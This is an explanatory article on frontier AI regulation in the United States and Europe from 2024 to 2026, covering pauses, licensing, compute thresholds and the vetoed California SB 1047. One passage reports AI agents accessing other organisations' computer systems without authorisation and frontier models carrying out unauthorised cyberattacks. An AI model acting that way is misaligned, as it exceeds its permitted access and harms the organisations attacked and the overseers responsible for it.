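# Frontier AI regulation in the United States and Europe, 2024 to 2026, and how it treats pausing or slowing development

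## How a law can slow the development of AI

Frontier AI regulation covers the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT or Gemini. Legislators in the United States and Europe have written most of it since 2024. They mainly worry about rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without supervision. US bills call this catastrophic risk and often set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. As of December 2026, most of the laws that have passed require developers to publish safety documents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. Several bills, none of them enacted, would make developers wait for approval or stop work altogether.

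A rule slows development only when some step in the work has to wait for it. If a company can write a mandatory report while its model is still training, the report takes money and staff time but doesn't delay the release. If an official must approve the report before release, the company has to wait for that approval. Two laws with nearly the same paperwork can therefore have very different effects on speed, depending on what each forbids the developer to do until the paperwork is finished.

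### The stages at which a rule can act

Work on a frontier model starts with data centres, large buildings full of specialised computer chips. The developer then trains the model, which takes weeks or months. Once the model is finished, staff can use it inside the company (internal use), and the company may later give outsiders access (deployment).

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would act at the earliest of these points. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it as S. 4214 on 25 March 2026. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including work already under way, but existing centres could keep running. A company that already had enough chips for its next model could train that model on schedule and would be affected later. The bill covers any site above 20 megawatts with very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling,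 whether or not the operator trains frontier models there.

A halt on training is more direct, because a model gets its abilities from training. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed one in September 2026 in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill's pause would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training. Coverage would depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many of these texts use training compute to decide whom they cover.

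A company's internal use of its AI models is easy to leave out of a law, since nobody outside the company sees it. A company can use a new model to write code and run experiments for the next one. If that goes far enough, with few humans involved, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. A rule that covers only release does not apply to this internal use. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to publish how they decide whether to deploy a model and, separately, how they decide whether to use it themselves.

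Deployment has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use. The FRONTIER Act defines it as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is for that party to test it. S. 2938, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, expressly includes the release of an open-source system in its definition. Delaying deployment postpones sales and public access to the model. It doesn't stop the developer from training a successor in the meantime, though lost revenue may eventually limit that training.

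### The instruments and what they cost in time

Disclosure rules usually don't delay a developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a guide to the FRONTIER Act from one of its sponsors, describes a transparency report on a model's capabilities, intended uses and risks. The developer would have to publish it before or when it deploys the model, so it could release both at once. Large developers would also have to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them, and they would have at least a year after enactment to prepare it. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

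Audits also mostly run alongside development. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. The very largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to answer the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on the answer. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no point at which a release must wait for these documents. An audit could still cause delay indirectly, because a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could stop the model.

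A waiting period is a gap between finishing a model and releasing it. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a voluntary version in President Trump's executive order of June 2026, under which developers may submit a frontier model to the government up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners". A company that declines the review faces no delay from it. For a company that takes part, the delay depends on when the review starts. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and needs the whole month for its own tests. A 30-day government review adds no delay if it starts on 1 March, but adds a month if it starts on 31 March.

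Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the Sanders–Casar bill would require two approvals: government authorisation to develop a qualifying model, and then approval of the model itself before deployment. The length of each wait would depend largely on how many examiners the authority employs and what evidence they ask for, so a well-prepared developer might wait a few weeks or most of a year for a licence. By contrast, The Standard reports that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release.

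An emergency order applies to one company's model, so it does not slow most developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. A developer that received both orders and no renewal could therefore have its model suspended for up to 135 days.

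A pause stops all the developers it covers at the same time. It may last a fixed number of months or until a certain event. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, development could resume only after a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. No one knows how long that would take. The FRONTIER Act would give an existing department 180 days to write its main regulations, but the Sanders–Casar pause would also have to wait for Congress to fund a new department and for the department to hire its staff. The length would also depend on whether the administration favored the pause, since it could issue rules quickly, perhaps thin ones, to end the pause or work slowly to extend it.

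The data-centre bill is harder to classify. Sanders calls it a moratorium, and the U.S. Senate text lists conditions for ending it, including federal approval of AI products before release and protection against higher electricity bills. But future laws must guarantee these conditions, and one of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium. If Congress passed no such laws, construction would never resume. The bill would therefore work much like a ban, which is a prohibition that lasts until new legislation lifts it.

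The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban superintelligence, roughly meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. The ban would not delay companies whose models fall well short of the definition, but it would prevent any company from building a model that meets it, however long the company was prepared to wait. The ban's effect therefore depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from before the bill's introduction, Sanders and Casar defined it as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which is a lower threshold than the word suggests.

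### Who makes the rules

In the United States, both the states and Congress can legislate on AI. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier-safety statutes (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which would displace state law on the same subjects. A federal bill needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Any bill that has not passed when the current two-year Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry shows only its introduction on 23 July 2026 and its referral to two House committees. The president can act alone by executive order, which directs federal agencies but cannot create new duties for private companies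 unless an existing statute authorizes them. Roll Call notes that the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews of new models before settling on voluntary ones. The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states, and it also covers foreign companies that offer their models there. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and legislates on AI separately.

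### How pausing entered politics

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, brought the idea of halting AI development to a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. If the labs would not stop quickly, the signatories wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

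The labs kept training, and no government intervened. But the letter also made other requests, including a dedicated regulator, outside auditing and the tracking of large pools of computing power, and versions of these appear in many later bills.

A second appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, came on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported an unusual mix of supporters, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. The institute later listed 134,015 signatures on its own site.

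The signatories described it differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are fair. The prohibition has conditions for ending, as a pause does, but it could last indefinitely because nobody is responsible for deciding when the conditions of scientific agreement and public support have been met.

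In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the then-current unregulated development. Hardin reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, since a person can want some regulation and still want the race.

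The U.S. Senate text of the data-centre moratorium bill, from March 2026, quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement in its findings. It also cites remarks by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic that they would favour pausing or slowing down if others did the same. Loss of control over AI was one of several concerns in the bill, along with jobs, electricity prices and the climate.

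Over the summer of 2026, AI companies acknowledged that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had accessed other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office dated 3 September, gave these incidents as a reason for both the proposed pause and the proposed ban. The press release is a partisan source, and its phrase "escaping human control" is the sponsors' interpretation of what happened. However, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also describes frontier models carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

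The incidents drew attention to the bill but did not bring it close to passing. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but noted that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Employees also wrote their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast".

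By early December the Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress after the midterm elections, and the Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas might end up in a final law. A new group called Irreplaceable had just started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Sanders was by then calling AI a national emergency. He intends to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

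## How compute thresholds decide who is covered

Most of these laws and bills usually apply only to developers that train a model with more than a set number of operations, either 10^25 or 10^26. Because the higher threshold is ten times the lower, the choice between them matters most to companies some way behind the leaders.

Companies know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve and pay for the chips. A law based on compute can therefore attach duties to a run that has barely begun. Ideally a law would sort models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can test a model before it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of an international power to pause AI, recommends compute thresholds partly because they allow early intervention and partly because a number of operations is an objective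 quantity.

Training compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. Very few companies can afford frontier amounts of compute, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this its main argument for a compute threshold. It argues that a threshold would apply only to those companies' frontier training runs, which they can carry out only once or twice a year, and would require nothing from the rest of the industry.

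### Estimating training compute

The usual rule of thumb for training compute (C) is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these N counts only the parameters in use.

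Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

The model is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just below the 10^26 threshold in several US texts. If the developer then uses 10% more compute for further training, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26. The model then exceeds the US threshold only if the law counts that later training.

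People outside the company can rarely do this calculation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold both inputs, the parameter count and the dataset size. Regulators mostly rely on the figure the company reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and finds that none has an independent technical way to check a reported figure or detect an unreported training run.

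### The thresholds compared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first US compute threshold. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their training plans, their security for the finished model and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. The order also covered large computing clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as those with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

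The cluster threshold is a speed, while the model threshold is a total number of operations. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of a cluster's theoretical speed, so reaching that total would take about a month. The order therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model within weeks, as well as the models themselves.

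Several US bills adopted the order's compute threshold, which outlasted President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025. They include California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024; SB 53, which the state enacted in 2025; and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938. The Sanders–Casar superintelligence bill instead uses the EU's lower threshold, according to the sponsors' summary cited in Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

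| Text and status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Revenue or spending test | Later training | Who can change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | No specific rule | Secretary of Commerce |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model counts from 3 × 10^25 operations if it costs over $10 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
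| SB 53 (in force) | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Counts towards the total | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Above 10^25 | None | Counts towards the total; one-third rule for other companies' modifications | European Commission |
| S. 2938 (introduced) | Above 10^26 | None | No specific rule | Secretary of Energy proposes; Congress must approve by law |
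| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; for the top tier, above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Counts towards the total | Commerce Department, upwards only |
| Superintelligence bill (introduced) | At least 10^25 | None in published accounts | Pause would also bar fine-tuning | Secretary of the new AI department, every year |

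The money tests mostly protect smaller companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, cites that bill's $100 million as an example of a cost-based threshold. This was close to the cost of reaching the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. But chips get cheaper, so the cost test would have exempted more and more models above 10^26.

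SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use thresholds based on the developer's finances instead of the cost of one model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it meets both a revenue test and an AI spending test, with its affiliates' amounts included in each. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research over three years but sold almost nothing would therefore not have the duties of a large developer, even if its model were the most capable. Few companies are in that position, but a well-funded laboratory that builds models only for its own research could be.

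### How the laws count fine-tuning

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer trains it further on the results. The developer in the example above would cross 10^26 under either text, even if it stopped the original run at 9.6 × 10^25 and called all later training a modification.

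Neither text is as clear about a company that modifies another developer's model. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds a tiny amount of training. Under a literal reading, the startup's version includes the compute of the original run, so it is a frontier model too. The money tests would exempt most startups from the heavier duties, but not from those that apply to every frontier developer.

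Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 3.2 × 10^25, and ordinary fine-tuning almost always uses less. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold. The rule is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of risk because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training.

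S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer, but it doesn't specify how much modification is substantial or whether fine-tuning can push a model over the compute threshold.

### Who can move the line

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Companies build larger models every year, so there is reason to raise the threshold as more of them cross it, including models that no longer stand out. But researchers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, which is a reason to lower it, because a model that would once have been above the threshold can later fall below it.

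The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill would require the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, with a review at least every two years. If a developer found a way to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, only Congress could bring it under the Act, by amending the law. The restriction does give companies below the threshold some certainty that officials will not extend the rules to them.

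The European Commission has more freedom to change its threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* explains that the Commission can update the EU figure and add new benchmarks through delegated acts, which do not need the full approval of the European Parliament. Under S. 2938, any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress enacted into law, which is nearly as hard as passing a new bill. The superintelligence bill would make changes easiest, with the secretary of the new department adjusting the number every year, according to The Standard. These adjustments matter more in that bill than in the other texts because the number would decide which developers have to stop.

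### Does compute still measure what matters?

The oldest criticism of compute thresholds is that training becomes more efficient, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* accepts this criticism, though its whole proposal relies on compute thresholds, and calls for regulators who can revise them quickly.

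Distillation is a related problem because a developer can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which picks up much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU's definition of training compute covers some distillation because it includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't mention distillation.

Compute spent at run time is harder to fit into any of these laws. A model that works on a problem for an hour can give much better answers than the same model replying at once, and none of the extra compute is used for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to run-time compute. It draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components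 of existing models, expanding an existing model and spending unusually large amounts of compute at run time. Better counting of training compute could catch much of the first three but not the last, because it involves no additional training.

GPT-5 is the usual example of training compute failing as a proxy for capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had focused more on reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, so GPT-5 is weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering, but it does show that a law cannot rank two models by compute alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly calls pre-training, the long first stage of training on general data, a good example of how a proxy can go wrong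 now that reinforcement learning and run-time compute matter more.

A separate argument is about where the frontier now lies. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. It inferred some of these where companies published no figures, by looking for models that scored as well as ones already known to be above the line. By late 2026 the leading models used far more compute. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put them at roughly 10^27. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, a developer now reaching 10^25 is some 40 months behind the leaders, and one reaching 10^26 is about 20 months behind.

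Sacks was objecting to a draft bill by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. He is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, but the framework behind the draft doesn't rely on compute alone. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Most startups have neither. Sacks's objection is stronger against the EU AI Act and the superintelligence bill, which set compute thresholds without a revenue or budget test.

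### A first filter, and the alternatives

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. The EU AI Act comes closest to using one this way. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues more generally that risk varies continuously, so any sharp threshold will misclassify some cases near it.

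How much a threshold's errors matter depends on what the law does to the models above it. If the law only requires a published safety document, the developer of a harmless model that is wrongly included loses some staff time. Under a pause, the same mistake would stop the developer's work. A crude threshold is therefore much easier to defend in SB 53 than in the superintelligence bill, which has the lower threshold and the most severe consequence.

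One alternative is to regulate developers according to their revenue or research spending, with less attention to individual models. These figures appear in company accounts and do not fall when a company moves its compute from training to run time. A threshold based on them would also cover all of a company's models, including those it keeps for internal use. But it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, perhaps by distilling a larger one. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that its proposals would work much the same with a compute, revenue or spending threshold, if regulators can change the threshold over time.

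The other alternative is to measure capability directly. Large developers already do this in their safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability levels that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, and proposes using the same levels to decide which customers may have access to a model. A law based on capability would avoid most of the problems with compute, because it would apply however a model gained its abilities. But someone would have to test the model first, and the law would still need a rule for deciding which models to test. Tests for known dangers also do not reveal unknown ways for a model to fail, which is partly why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favors compute.

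## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or very large damage. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, both chambers of the California legislature had passed the final text by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Many of the later American texts keep parts of the bill.

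### The duties, stage by stage

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have imposed its first duties before training began. A developer planning a model above the bill's compute and $100 million cost thresholds would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down fully. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

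The bill also required the developer to put a written safety and security protocol into effect before training. The protocol had to set out how the company would test for the risk of critical harm and the conditions, chosen by the company, under which it would order a full shutdown. The company had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General, but nobody had to approve it before training began. Writing a first protocol could take a while. Anthropic (2024) told legislators in July that its leaders had spent "a number of months" on the company's own equivalent. A developer could do that work while waiting for chips, so the delay would probably have been small.

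Before releasing a trained model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The same duties would have applied before the developer used the model internally for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. A company that wanted to use a new model to write code for the next one would apparently have had to finish the assessment first, even if it never meant to sell the model.

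The bill then barred any such use or release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The definition included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The ban had no time limit. A developer could release the model once it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level, and the developer initially made that judgment itself.

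This provision was the most likely to stop a model, and it would have been hardest on companies that publish their models for anyone to download. The tests would have had to cover later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company can keep its filters in place on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on a copy that someone else controls.

The rest of the paperwork would not have delayed a release. From 2026, the bill would have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after first using or releasing the model, and report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train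 a covered model and be able to shut down those customers' machines, though the bill did not say when to shut them down.

### Liability and whistleblowers

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation, but fines would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model whose training compute cost $200 million. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

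Injunctions had no such condition. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop any violation, which might have meant halting a training run that began without a protocol or ordering a company to withdraw a dangerous model. The bill set no maximum length for such an order, but state officials could not have stopped a model without suing and getting the order from a judge.

The bill let employees take their concerns to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner and forbade retaliation. The protection extended to contractors who helped assess critical risks. It also covered warnings about models below the threshold, even where the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who had complained. None of these provisions could delay a model directly, but before a release an employee may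 be the only person able to tell the Attorney General that there are grounds to sue.

### How the bill changed during 2024

Earlier versions of the bill would have slowed developers more. In May, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, joined other industry groups in opposing a version that required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before they began training. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described another version that, from 2028, would have required developers to get a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a model. The committee correctly wrote that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime", since no official would have approved the model, but release would still have depended on the auditor's approval. The final text would have required a yearly audit but no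 certificate.

The biggest changes came on 15 August, as the bill went through the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators rewrote it. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state was likely to prescribe the wrong ones. It wanted companies to write their own protocols, and to share the liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Before any harm occurred, it wanted the state to act only against missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the August amendments. Most of the amendments are taken from a list in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors.

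| Matter | Before 15 August | Final text | What Anthropic had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, whose rules a nine-member Board of Frontier Models must approve | No Division |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat | Much narrower powers before harm |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Protocol quality as a factor in judging reasonable care |
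| Details of specific tests | Before training | Before deployment | No full list of tests before training |
| Compliance documents | Signed under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty | No perjury penalty |
| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Required | Dropped |

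Anthropic was the most visible winner, but other groups had pushed for changes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had also attacked the perjury clause, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) had asked Wiener to protect open-source developers. One of the August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning another company's model. Wiener said in a statement that he had addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" without accepting every request (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024).

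The power to sue before harm occurred shrank less than it appears to in the table. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the June version allowed a court to order a full shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The final text no longer mentions shutdown or deletion as remedies, but it lets a court grant an injunction or "any other relief" it thinks appropriate, and it applies the condition about harm only to fines. Calvin responds that California law already reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury. In August, Anthropic still called the power "a vector for overreach".

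### The votes and the campaign

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported final votes of 49–15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29–9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48–16 and 30–9.

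OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that frontier models are a matter of national security and that the federal government should regulate them. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". He was mostly right, because OpenAI's letter mentions the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that federal agencies should do that work.

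Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on the same day, 21 August, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It agreed that federal rules would be better in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time, because it thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

Meta complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists the company among the opponents who feared the bill would hurt innovation.

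Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the bill would harm startups. It called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because many startups had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's total funding. In its own letter, the firm named only three models above even 3 × 10^25 operations, all from Google, Meta or OpenAI. The firm's constitutional objection was stronger. The bill required no connection between a developer and California, so the firm expected a court challenge on the grounds that it burdened interstate commerce. The August amendments did not add a requirement for such a connection.

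The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the proposal "troubling" in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. She thought it would protect big technology companies at the expense of universities and small firms. By then Li had her own startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million.

Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to legislate on and that the bill put hypothetical dangers ahead of present ones such as discrimination. She also feared that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off. The final text limits the shutdown requirement to models the developer controls, which developers can already switch off. After the amendments, Lofgren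 and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the new public reporting but still opposed the bill. They pointed out that a model released openly in another state would reach California through the internet, and they preferred federal controls on the physical materials used to make weapons.

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and, more cautiously, Elon Musk. Hinton called it "a very sensible approach" to balancing the promise of AI against its risks. The Assembly committee argued that the bill's risk assessments largely matched what the big developers already claimed to do, so companies that were telling the truth would have to do little more.

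### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that safety protocols should be mandatory and that California may act without Congress. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

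He read the bill correctly on this point. The state agency that could adjust the compute threshold could not change the cost test, so a model that was cheap to train but had dangerous abilities would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it. However, this is a reason to widen the bill rather than veto it, because a law that misses some dangerous models can still reduce the danger from the ones it covers.

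Newsom's other criticism was that the bill ignored whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The bill did not take the setting into account, but size only determined which models a developer had to assess. Whether the developer could then release a model depended on its risk of critical harm, so a large model that could only summarise emails would have passed easily.

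A test based on use is also a poor fit for these harms. It makes sense for software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, where the danger comes from the decision the software is used to make. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general chatbot from home, which is not a high-risk environment by any ordinary definition. Thieves could also steal a model before anyone deployed it.

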